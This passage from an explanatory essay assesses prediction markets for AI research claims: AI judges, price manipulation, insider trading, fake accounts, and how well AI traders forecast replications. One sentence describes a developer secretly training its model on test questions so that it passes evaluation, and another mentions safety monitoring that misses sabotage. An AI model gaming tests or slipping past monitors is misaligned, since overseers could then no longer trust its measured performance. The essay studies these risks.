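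This is weak evidence for Hubinger's scheme. The comparison was with the model's first answer, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the question several times, even without an opponent. The stopping rule is also loose. It counts predictions of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 as agreement, although the answer has switched from "no" to "yes". Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but concede that in some set-ups debate improved more on its own starting point. They assumed good faith on both sides and had no human overseer, so their results don't show whether people would end up with true beliefs, which is the main doubt about the scheme.

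*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea from yes-or-no predictions to any decision. Copies of an AI system take turns supplying information, and after each turn the overseer records what they would now decide. The overseer waits until all the information is in to estimate how much each piece improved the decision. The reward for each piece is that estimate minus the cost of the information.

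Waiting until the end to score information removes the gain from telling half-truths. In one of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's examples, the overseer initially gives an event a 10% chance. A half-truth raises this to 40%, and the missing context brings it back to 20%. If the overseer scored each piece on arrival with the logarithmic rule, the half-truth would score 0.31 and the whole story only 0.04. Under the new mechanism, a second copy can supply the context and score 0.09, while the half-truth scores −0.05, so the first copy does better by telling the whole story at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can gain by adding to, and the others stay silent.

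They also show how a true claim can lose. Someone may raise an objection that is wrong but easy to make, when the only convincing reply costs more than it would earn. The first copy can predict this, so it never makes the claim. Such cases are common in research. Anyone can suggest that a sample was contaminated, but ruling that out may take a new experiment. They have built a working server for trading information but have not tested whether the mechanism makes decisions more accurate.

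### AI judges

An AI judge is cheap. Kota cites a UMA program that settles questions for about half a cent each, with roughly 90% accuracy. At that price, ruling on 10,000 claims would cost about $50.

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who wrote the piece for a16z crypto, an investor's newsletter, proposes choosing an AI model as the judge before trading starts. The contract would name the exact version of the model, its instructions and the sources it may consult, and a blockchain would record all this so that nobody could change it. The model would own no tokens and have no bets. It will make mistakes, but Hall argues that traders can allow for them as long as the model is predictable.

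That may be enough for a fair bet, but not for a price that people use as a measure of trust. If traders know that the judge tends to accept papers with long statistical appendices, they will buy contracts on those papers, and the price will reproduce the judge's mistake. A fully specified judge also makes the market redundant, because anyone can run the same model on the same paper for a few cents and see the verdict in advance. Betting adds information only if the judge will be given evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as the log of a rerun or a year of follow-up papers.

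Published error rates come from questions about events. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly settled 89.3% of Polymarket questions, while the answers people proposed to UMA were right 98.2% of the time. Models had particular trouble with the order of events and with questions that took a lot of work, such as counting how often a speaker said a phrase.

Kota tested three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, another betting platform, and gave all three the same search results. The best model was right on 82.4% of the questions, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right on 83.4%. When the models discussed each question first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that were confident but wrong led others to change correct answers. The models were unanimous and confident on 47% of the questions,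 and were right on 97.9% of those. That implies an accuracy of only about 71% on the rest, which Kota would send to human judges.

In hard cases, it is difficult to say what counts as an error. Wen and colleagues had five models rule on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the models agreed with UMA's verdict on 71% to 90% of them. But the token holders who decided those verdicts may have been wrong. The models also varied greatly in consistency. When asked each question three times, Qwen Max gave the same answer every time on 96% of the questions, while GPT-4o did so on only 64%. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either. The model with the lowest agreement, 71%, gave the same answer all three times on 86% of the questions.

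The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But research claims are harder to judge than most of the questions tested. Only ten of Kota's 1,189 questions concerned science and technology, and in most of the others the judge only had to find a report of something that had already happened. There may be no such report for a new research claim, so the judge has to evaluate the work itself.

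Even a good judge can badly distort prices when most claims are unsound. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are sound and the judge is right about 90% of each kind. It will accept 900 sound claims and 900 unsound ones. Traders who can predict its verdicts will push all 1,800 prices close to 1, although only half of those claims are sound.

### When author, trader and judge are the same model

The problem gets worse if the model that judges a claim also wrote it and bet on it. Suppose an AI system's paper makes a false claim because of a mistake that the system's model can't detect. Traders running on that model buy the contract up to 0.95, and a judge running on it rules that the claim is right. The market's Brier score on this claim is 0.0025, which is almost perfect. If a real check had settled the bet as false, the score would have been 0.9025. So the market's measured accuracy can improve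 as the author, traders and judge become more alike, even though its prices become less informative.

Such a market also drives out the people who could correct it. As in a self-resolving market, a human expert who bets against the shared mistake loses money. After a few losses, she will either leave or start betting on the model's opinion instead of her own.

Using a judge from another company helps only partly. Kota's three models came from different developers, but their errors still had pairwise correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. If three models that are each right 80% of the time made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, but Kota's vote was only one point more accurate than the best single model. Models from one family presumably share even more mistakes. Giving the judge different evidence from the author's, such as the results of running the code on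 new data, would probably help more than using a judge from another company.

Adding a few real checks can only partly correct an AI judge's errors. Take a false claim that the judge is certain to accept and that has a 5% chance of passing a check. If the sponsor checks 2% of claims and lets the judge settle the rest, a $1 "yes" contract is worth 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 1, or $0.981. Even if the sponsor multiplies gains and losses by 50 on the checked claims, the break-even price is about $0.52. If the sponsor instead cancels the bets on unchecked claims, the break-even price is $0.05. Where real checks are possible, the sponsor should not let the AI judge settle any bets.

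For claims that nobody can test, the sponsor can at least estimate how often the judge is wrong. It could mix 200 claims whose results are known but unpublished into the judge's queue, without marking them. If the judge got 90% of them right, its true accuracy on claims of that kind would lie within about four percentage points of that figure. Its accuracy on untestable claims could be lower, because the claims that people can test may well be easier to judge.

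## Manipulation of prices and outcomes

Some people will want to influence the price of a contract, and others will be able to change the result that settles it. A laboratory can buy contracts on its own claim to make the claim look sound, but it has to bear any trading losses. Someone who runs a check can fake the result that pays, and loses almost nothing unless somebody notices. An author who knows that a result is weak can bet against it and take money from people who trusted the paper.

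### Buying a high price

Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of passing its check and trades at 0.30, with an LMSR market maker and *b* = 100. The laboratory behind the claim wants the price at 0.90, perhaps because customers look at it, or because the sponsor mostly checks claims with lower prices. It has to buy about 304 "yes" contracts for $195. It gains $110 if the claim passes and loses the $195 if the claim fails, for an average loss of $103.

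Anyone who knows the claim's real chance can now earn the same $103 on average by selling until the price is back at 0.30, whereas there was nothing to earn before the laboratory bought. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that manipulators are good for a market. They are "in essence noise traders", whose bets have nothing to do with whether the claim is true, and their losses pay other people to find out. Nobody would spend $50 on rerunning the code if the price were already about right, but the rerun is worth it when a trader can expect to earn $103.

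*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) turns this argument into a model. The manipulator has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the market price's distance from it. The other traders don't know the target, but they expect manipulation and adjust for it, so the average target has no effect on the price. A less predictable target can make prices more accurate on average, because informed traders then earn more.

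This protects a market on AI claims only if traders suspect manipulation and have a rough idea of its likely size. Otherwise, they may take the laboratory's purchase as a sign that somebody has seen good evidence. At least one trader must also be able to learn the truth for less than $103 and have the money to act on it.

The bet also needs a real chance of paying out. If the sponsor checks 2% of claims at ordinary payouts and refunds all other bets, the laboratory's average loss and the reward for correcting the price both fall to $2. If the sponsor checks only claims priced below 0.80, a laboratory that keeps its price at 0.90 gets all its money back. Scaling up payouts to offset the low chance of a check brings the average loss back to $103, as long as every claim has some chance of being checked.

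Experiments with small groups give mixed results. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked uninformed observers to estimate the values of simple assets using only the prices at which informed traders exchanged them. When some traders had a reason to care about the observers' estimates, they tried to move prices, but the estimates were no less accurate. However, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could mislead observers.

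### A test in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that most of these experiments had students trade in a handful of markets on matters such as the number of balls in an urn. They instead tested manipulation on Manifold, which had about 10,000 active users. Its users traded in a play currency, which they could donate to charity at a rate of 100 units to the dollar.

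Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets, on subjects such as elections, wars and the progress of AI, into three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in another until it fell by five, and left the third alone. Each market already had at least ten traders, with an average of 27, and no bet cost more than the equivalent of $2.

The bets opened a gap of 10 points between average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half the effect of a very cheap bet therefore lasted two months.

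The effect faded more slowly in thinly traded markets. In markets with a below-median number of traders, other traders undid 17% of the change in the first week, compared with 33% in the rest. They undid 47% when the same question appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% when it did not, but that difference could be due to chance. A market on an AI claim will usually have few traders and no second source of estimates.

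The effects of manipulation also persisted in real-money markets. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency was worth a dollar per unit, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. The gap shrank over the next six days, perhaps faster than in the play-money markets, but average prices stayed higher in the "yes" group throughout.

In their model, the effects last for two reasons. Cautious traders with limited money don't reverse the whole move even if they are sure it was wrong. In a simulation with 11 such traders, only about 40% of a five-point push disappeared. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence, and if they adopted it completely as their own estimate, none of the push would disappear.

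These results don't refute Hanson and Oprea, because their traders know that a manipulator may be at work, whereas Manifold's users had little reason to suspect one. Five points is also a small change, and a jump from 0.30 to 0.90 might prompt somebody to investigate. But a laboratory could make many small purchases. If their effects added up, which nobody has tested, ten purchases that each raised the price by five points would leave it 28 points too high two months later.

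Other evidence suggests that some markets correct themselves better. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 1998 experiment in which the effects of bets placed at racetracks vanished within about 20 minutes. But racetrack bettors have seen many similar races, and the experimenter cancelled the bets before each race. In Galanis's experiment with AI traders, markets opened at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. The opening price made no detectable difference on average, but it did matter in the hardest of the four puzzles.

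### The cost compared with the prize

A brief spike achieves little if readers look at the average price over several weeks, so the laboratory has to hold the price at 0.90. It won't need many purchases to do this if the claim attracts as few trades as those in Replication Markets did. Suppose three traders each push the price back to 0.30, and the laboratory buys enough to restore it every time. Including the first purchase, the laboratory buys four times, spends $778 and loses $413 on average.

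That loss is small compared with what a trusted result can be worth. If a high market price led an investor to provide 0.1% of the roughly $2.6 billion it costs to bring a new drug to market, the laboratory would receive $2.6 million, more than 6,000 times its average loss.

The sponsor can't fix this by making prices harder to move. A single push from 0.30 to 0.90 would cost $2.6 million on average only if *b* were about 2.5 million, and the sponsor could then lose up to $1.7 million on every claim that opened at 0.50. It is more practical for the investor to pay for a check before relying on the price. The ordinary cost of manipulation may be enough to deter it on the many claims that nobody would pay thousands of dollars to promote.

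### Changing the result

A bettor can also tamper with whatever settles the bet. On two evenings in April 2026, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Polymarket used those readings to settle bets on the daily high. France's weather service suspected tampering and went to the police. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) includes a hair dryer and a lighter among the suggested explanations. A nearby station recorded no such jump.

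If the bet involved fraud, the bettor only had to warm the single sensor that settled it. A bet on a research claim is just as vulnerable to manipulation if a single team's result settles it.

Bettors may also pressure the person who reports the result. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) gives the example of Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent who reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Traders had staked more than $14 million on a question that his report could settle. Some asked him to change the report, one offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to do so, and one threatened Fabian's life.

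Random audits with scaled payouts increase this danger because they concentrate the money on a few claims. With gains and losses multiplied by 50, the earlier trader who moved a price from 0.50 to 0.80 is $6,931 better off if the claim passes than if it fails. The tester who decides the result may be paid $200, so she could offer him several times that amount and still come out ahead.

Sabotaging a replication is easier than faking a successful one. A tester can make a sound claim fail by using a wrong setting or a contaminated sample and later calling it a mistake, but making a false claim pass usually means inventing data. The sponsor can guard against sabotage by letting a second team try and paying out "yes" bets if either team succeeds, but then a single dishonest team can make a false claim pass. Requiring the two teams to agree, and paying for a third test if they don't, protects against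 both sabotage and faked success but costs more.

A developer could also interfere by sending testers a version of its model that it has secretly trained on the test questions. To prevent this, the sponsor should take a copy of the model before the market opens and choose the questions afterwards.

### Signed readings, blind testers and deposits

Tomašev and colleagues want laboratory instruments to contain a secure chip that adds a digital signature, the time and the machine's settings to every measurement. A custody record would then track the data. A tester could no longer type in invented numbers or alter the figures later without leaving a trace.

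This safeguard would not have worked in the Paris case, because a secure sensor would have signed a genuine reading of artificially warm air. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest both further monitoring and proof of where a chemical compound came from before anyone measures it. Where a second instrument exists, such as the nearby weather station in Paris, comparing the two readings is a simpler defence.

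They also want to assign testers at random and hide from them who made the claim and what other testers have found. This is meant to stop an author and a tester from colluding to validate a false result and split the reward. The author's identity would be hard to hide in a betting market, because the claim trades in public and a tester can look it up. Hiding the testers' names from traders until the results are in seems more achievable, and would make it harder to bribe or threaten the testers.

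Another safeguard is a deposit that a laboratory loses if a later audit finds its data false. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for laboratories that sell their negative results, since a laboratory might invent failures to steer rivals away from a promising idea. Testers could also post deposits. Suppose a tester could get a $1,000 bribe, and the sponsor repeats 10% of tests and detects 90% of the fakes it repeats. The deposit would then have to exceed $1,000/(0.10 × 0.90), or about $11,100.

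At 5% interest, locking up an $11,100 deposit for a year costs an honest tester about $556, nearly three times the fee for the test. The sponsor could pay the interest, but a small university laboratory may not have the $11,100. Tomašev and colleagues concede that deposits favour rich institutions. An audit must also prove fabrication rather than just get a different result, because correct findings sometimes fail to replicate. If 20% of honest tests give a wrong result, taking the deposit after every disagreement would mostly punish honest testers who were unlucky.

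### What only the author knows

Authors know how many runs failed and which data they left out, so others could learn a lot from their bets. Suppose readers price a paper's claim at 0.70, but its author knows the chance is only 0.10. If *b* = 100, he earns $79 on average by selling until the price reaches 0.10, and everyone who looks at the price learns that something is wrong.

US commodities law, which covers many betting contracts, is fairly tolerant of trading on private knowledge. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that traders don't break the main anti-fraud rule just by knowing something that others do not. In general, they break it if they obtain or use confidential information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. The paper distinguishes this "informational risk" from the "structural risk" that a trader can influence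 the event itself. A result's authors pose both risks, because they know its weaknesses and also decide what to publish.

Inside knowledge can make a betting market's prices more accurate, but the chance to profit from it also gives people a reason to steal it. Bloomberg Government's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025) reports that bets on María Corina Machado surged shortly after midnight in Norway on the day she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian Nobel Institute later concluded that the leak of her name most likely came from a cyberattack, according to MercoPress' *Betting spike ahead of Machado's Nobel Peace Prize and suspected cyber breach* (2026). In a market on AI research claims, the unpublished results of a replication would be an obvious target for theft.

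The main objection to letting authors bet against their own papers is that it rewards them for publishing weak work. If an AI system can write a plausible but faulty paper for $20, its operator clears $59 on each one in the example above, or $59,000 on 1,000 papers. The money comes from the sponsor's subsidy and from traders who believed the papers. Traders would eventually notice that this system's claims usually fail and price them near 0.10 from the start, which would end the profit. But the operator could start again under a new name, which would make traders suspicious of honest newcomers too.

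Platforms and employers have mostly responded with bans. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using the company's confidential information on betting platforms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

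A ban on insider trading removes the reward for publishing weak work, but it also keeps useful information out of the price. The loss is greatest for safety claims, because the developer's staff hold most of the evidence. An engineer may know that her company's monitoring program misses most sabotage, but if she can't trade, the contract on its effectiveness may stay at 0.95. The company would probably dismiss her for betting against it anyway, so a protected way to report the problem directly to the sponsor or a regulator would be more useful than permission to bet.

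The case for banning testers is much stronger. A tester's findings become public when she reports them, so if she can't trade first, the market gets them only a little later. The problem has already come up in accounting. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reports on an auditor accused of betting on companies that his firm audited.

Requiring authors to disclose their sales is milder than a ban. If they must announce a sale before making it, other traders will probably sell first, leaving the authors little profit and so little reason to speak up. Announcing it afterwards lets them keep the $79, so they are still rewarded for weak work.

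Author stakes instead make authors bet on their own claims. For example, a sponsor could require each author to buy 100 "yes" contracts at a fixed $0.50 and hold them until the claim is checked. An author whose claim has a 90% chance of passing expects to gain $40, and one whose claim has a 10% chance expects to lose $40. The sponsor should sell these contracts outside the market so that the purchase doesn't raise the price. However, an expected loss of $40 won't deter an author whose career depends on the paper, and an author can cancel out the stake by betting "no" through another account.

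A sensible rule might let authors bet on their own claims but not against them. Outsiders who find a mistake should be free to profit from it, since they did not introduce it.

### False identities

All of these rules depend on knowing who is trading. If the sponsor limits each trader to $50 per claim and *b* = 100, a laboratory with one account can raise a price from 0.30 only to 0.58, but with four accounts it can reach 0.90. Under the LMSR, a given price move costs the same in total however many accounts share the trades. The limit also restrains honest experts. A trader who finds a serious bug in a claim priced at 0.90 can lower the price only to 0.55 with her $50.

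Markets that give traders free points are even more vulnerable. In Replication Markets, someone with ten fake accounts would have had 3,000 points per round, enough to move 22 prices from 0.50 to 0.80.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that one operator could create many AI traders under different names to promote its own ideas. They call for deposits, strict identity checks on institutions, and more influence for traders with good reputations. Weighting traders by reputation limits the influence of new accounts, but an operator can build a good record on easy claims and then use it to promote an important false claim.

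Identifying AI traders is harder than identifying people, because a program can copy itself, create assistants or change the software it runs on. According to Tomašev and colleagues, giving such programs a lasting identity is an unsolved problem. For now, the sponsor could identify the person or company that funds each program and apply one limit to all of that funder's programs. A laboratory could still get round the limit by paying another company to trade for it.

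Monitoring trades can catch some of what identity checks miss. Kalshi noticed MrBeast's editor partly because his bets had "near-perfect" success. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) includes the case of a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A small research market can close a suspicious account, but it may struggle to persuade a prosecutor to take a case involving a few hundred dollars.

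Trading records are also harder to interpret in a research market. A near-perfect record may be a sign of manipulation, but a trader who reruns the code before every bet may have one too, and these are the traders a sponsor most wants to keep. Accounts that buy the same claims at the same time would normally suggest collusion, but AI traders running on the same language model might do this without any agreement between their owners.

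## Whether AI traders can tell sound claims from unsound ones

A person who could lose $50 on a bet has a reason to reread the code before placing it. An AI trader's owner has the same reason, but the program doesn't own the money and has nothing to spend it on. Payoffs improve the program's bets only if somebody uses them to change its budget, decide whether to keep it in the market, or train the model behind it.

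### What a stake does to a program

The simplest method moves money between programs according to how well they forecast. Suppose two programs with $100 each stake everything on every claim, splitting the money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their forecasts. One gives a claim a 0.80 chance of passing its check and the other gives it 0.40, so their bets balance at a price of 0.60. If the claim passes, the first program ends up with $133 and the second with $67. Neither program has changed, but the first now has twice as much influence on the next claim's price. Some early artificial markets worked roughly like this. According to *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues, 2021), Barbu and Lay represented each trader as a budget and a betting function, and adjusted the budgets after every training case.

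An operator can also delete the programs that lose money and copy the ones that win, or use profits as the reward when training a model. All these methods give more influence to the programs that best predict whatever settles the bets, which may be the result of a real check on the claim or just the market's closing price.

Merely telling a language model that it has money at stake does less. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models predict whether six others would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, the predictors gave only yes-or-no forecasts. In the rest, they also bet up to 100,000 units of an imaginary currency on each forecast and were told to finish as rich as possible. Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are below the 86% that a forecaster could have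 reached by always predicting success for the four models that were nearly always right and failure for the two that were usually wrong.

The size of the bets was more informative. The predictors were right on 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 units, but on only 74% of bets of 1,000 or less. Bet size can therefore show which of a model's forecasts to trust, at least on arithmetic. Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage might work just as well, but Todasco didn't test this.

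### Trading programs bred on past replications

The longest-running attempt to have programs bet on research claims uses much simpler traders than language models. Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues (2022) presented it in *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work*, building on the mathematics of Nakshatri and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Software turns each paper into a list of numbers. A later version used 41, covering the statistical results, the authors, the journal and the funding, among other things.
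2. Each past replication in the training data becomes a trader. If that study replicated, its trader buys only "yes" contracts, and otherwise only "no" contracts.
3. When a new paper arrives, each trader values its contract according to how closely the paper resembles its own study, and buys one contract at a time while that value exceeds the price.
4. An LMSR market maker adjusts the price after each purchase, and the final price is the forecast.

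If we leave out the terms for the current price and a fixed bias, a trader values a new paper at 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(1 − *d*))), where *d* is the weighted squared distance between that paper and the trader's own study. With *α* = 3, the value is 0.95 for a paper identical to that study, 0.50 at a distance of 1, and 0.05 at a distance of 2. The market therefore indicates whether the most similar earlier studies replicated.

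*Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) describes training traders with a genetic algorithm, which keeps those that make money on studies with known outcomes and removes the others. The survivors reproduce with small random changes to their settings.

Nakshatri and colleagues proved that such a market can match the outcomes of any finite set of past studies almost perfectly, as long as no two studies with identical numbers had different outcomes. But even a market that fits past studies perfectly can fail on new papers. It can predict new results reliably only if papers with similar numbers replicate at similar rates, and the numbers may omit something important, such as a mistake in the code.

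*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the SCORE programme's three AI systems, whose methods included artificial markets of this kind. The developers had many expert judgements but few replication results, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems matched the overall spread of human answers modestly well, but they failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. SCORE's human forecasters could separate them, with a median AUC of 0.76. Apparently, a system can copy the typical human answer without picking up the differences between claims that make human answers useful.

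### A public competition

In 2025 the Center for Open Science held a challenge, open to anyone, to predict which claims would replicate. Teams received data on past replications and details of a new set of claims, and scored each new claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. Andrew Tyner reports the results in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2026). The last column of the table compares the 20% of claims that the teams rated highest with the 20% they rated lowest.

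| Round | Claims scored | Teams | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 32 points |

In round 3, 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones. That is a useful difference, so it may seem odd that almost half the teams did worse than someone who always answered 50%. The explanation is that the Brier score combines three components:

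Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of all claims that replicated. It was about 0.25 in every round because roughly half the claims replicated. When claims are grouped by forecast, resolution measures how far each group's replication rate is from the overall rate, and calibration error measures how far it is from the group's forecast.

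Suppose a team divides the claims into two halves, which replicate at 61% and 29%. The overall rate is 45%, so uncertainty is 0.248. Each half lies 16 points from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.16², or 0.026. If the team forecast exactly 0.61 and 0.29, its Brier score would be 0.222. If it was overconfident and forecast 0.85 and 0.15, calibration error would add 0.039 and bring the score to 0.261, which is worse than forecasting 45% for every claim. Similar overconfidence seems to have occurred in round 3, where the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than those scores implied.

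The teams may have done worse in round 3 because its claims came from research on health behaviour, while the first two rounds covered social and behavioural science more broadly. Round 2 teams also had an advantage, since the organisers had released the first 132 outcomes for training. An AI trader that has learned from one research system's claims might also do worse on another system's.

Tyner's figures somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy because they use each team's best set of predictions, chosen once the outcomes were known. The round 3 comparison also uses only about eight claims at each end of a team's ranking. The organisers' preprint on the first two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, gives a median AUC of 0.53 in round 1 and 0.66 in round 2. With an AUC of 0.66, the laboratory in the earlier example, which can test 50 of 1,000 leads, of which 100 are sound,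 would find about 12 sound ones. It would find five by choosing at random and about 20 with the human forecasters' AUC of 0.76, although that figure comes from different claims. The Center for Open Science wants automated methods to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers them a workable way to assess research.

### People and programs in one market

Programs might still help if people traded alongside them and corrected their mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, by Tatiana Chakravorti and colleagues, tested this in April 2023 on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished. The programs had trained on 402 earlier replications. Ninety-seven researchers took part over six days. Each day's market covered five claims from one discipline and ran for 12 hours. Each person had $25 to bet on each claim, while each program had $500 so it would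 not run out.

The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the final price and the outcome. Lower is better. Only three disciplines had a market without programs.

| Discipline (five claims each) | People only | Mixed | Programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
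| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets "consistently matched or outperformed" the other two kinds. A critical review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, points out that their table contradicts this for psychology, marketing and education. The reviewers, who used language models to help write the review, also object that with five claims per discipline and no margins of error, a difference such as 0.411 against 0.414 means nothing.

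The error measure is also a poor choice because it rewards exaggeration. Across all 30 claims, the programs had an average error of 0.470 and the mixed markets 0.454, but someone who gave every claim a 100% chance would have had an average error of 0.433.

On other measures, the mixed markets did little or no better than the programs. The programs' prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, which implied that all 30 claims would replicate. They were right on 17, and the mixed markets were right on 16. In the mixed markets, people pushed five prices below 0.50, but only two of those five claims failed to replicate. Calculated from the published prices, the Brier scores are 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the mixed markets. Always answering 57%, the share of claims that replicated, would also have scored 0.246.

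The programs' ranking may have been slightly better than this suggests. Their prices, though in a narrow band, give an AUC of 0.62, and the mixed markets' prices give 0.65, but with only 30 claims both figures are compatible with guessing. On the 15 claims that also had a people-only market, the people were right on nine, the programs on eight and the mixed markets on seven. These differences are too small to show which of the three is most accurate. The experiment shows that a few dozen people with small budgets can move prices far from where programs leave them, but it doesn't show that this improves the prices.

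### Five versions of one model

These programs and competitions all dealt with claims by human researchers. In 2026, Shiro Takagi ran a small test on the output of an AI research system, described in *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?* Five copies of one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each claim and its evidence and gave a probability that the claim was right. Takagi told one copy to be a sceptic, another an optimist, a third a methodologist and a fourth an expert in the field. He told the fifth to start from a 60% chance and adjust. Nobody traded, and the "price" was the plain average of the five answers.

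Across 17 claims, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.177, which Takagi compares with the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%. That baseline is too easy to beat, because most of the claims counted as right. Takagi's calibration table lists 18 claims, one more than the stated total, and 13 of them counted as verified, so a forecaster who always said 72% would have scored about 0.20.

The larger problem is how Takagi decided which claims were right. If the AI system was still working on a claim, Takagi counted it as true when the system's own confidence was at least 0.7 and as false when it was below 0.5. For those claims, the five copies were predicting the system's opinion. Takagi says the copies saw each claim's full file, and that these files contain the system's confidence and the claim's status. Unless Takagi removed those entries first, the copies could read the answers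 they were supposed to predict.

The copy that started from 60% did best, at 0.145, and the sceptic did worst, at 0.289. When most claims count as true, a trader does well mostly by starting from a high probability, so these scores are weak evidence of anyone's ability to find errors. In a real market the sceptic would have lost money and influence, but with equal weights it lowered the average on every claim. If most of the claims had been false, the optimist would have lost money in a real market instead.

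The test cost less than $0.50, so it would be easy to repeat with several hundred claims, using a different company's model as the forecaster and an independent rerun to determine whether each claim is sound.

### Predicting experiments before they are run

A trader who can predict the results of experiments has a reason to doubt a surprising claim without finding a mistake in the paper. Language models have been fairly good at predicting social science results for some time. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with the measured effects in one large experiment. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, about the same as the 0.87 for a group of 119 experts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and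 colleagues) found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and 476 effects from 70 survey experiments.

The natural sciences have proved harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, based on papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%, so the best models at least matched the experts. Only 40% of the questions were multiple choice and the rest required a written answer or a number within a set range, so these scores are better than they look.

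The models could not tell which of their own answers were likely to be right, which is more worrying for a market. Experts and models both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible and about 80% of the time on those they rated easiest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy. A trader like that will bet as much on its bad forecasts as on its good ones, so letting it bet would add little to a plain average of forecasts. Todasco's models did vary their bets sensibly, but on much easier questions.

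Sehwag and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. The best evidence on current models comes from machine learning, which is also the field where AI systems produce many of their claims. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started with working programs for eight prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Three AI models proposed and implemented 288 changes to these programs. One change, for example, added a second model and averaged its predictions with the first one's, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then predicted the new score for each change from the original code, its score and the proposed change. After exclusions, 269 changes remained.

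Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its forecasts shared about half their variation with the actual changes (R² of 0.49). GPT-6 Astra was right about the direction 76% of the time, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, 69%. All five models underestimated large changes. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks, with R² for Opus 5.5 ranging from 0.94 on toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds.

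In the earlier example of 1,000 leads, a trader that was 82% accurate on both sound and unsound leads would pass 82 of the 100 sound ones and 162 of the 900 unsound ones. A laboratory that tested 50 of the leads the trader passed would find about 17 sound ones, rather than the five it would find by choosing at random from all 1,000. But about two-thirds of those the trader passed would still be unsound.

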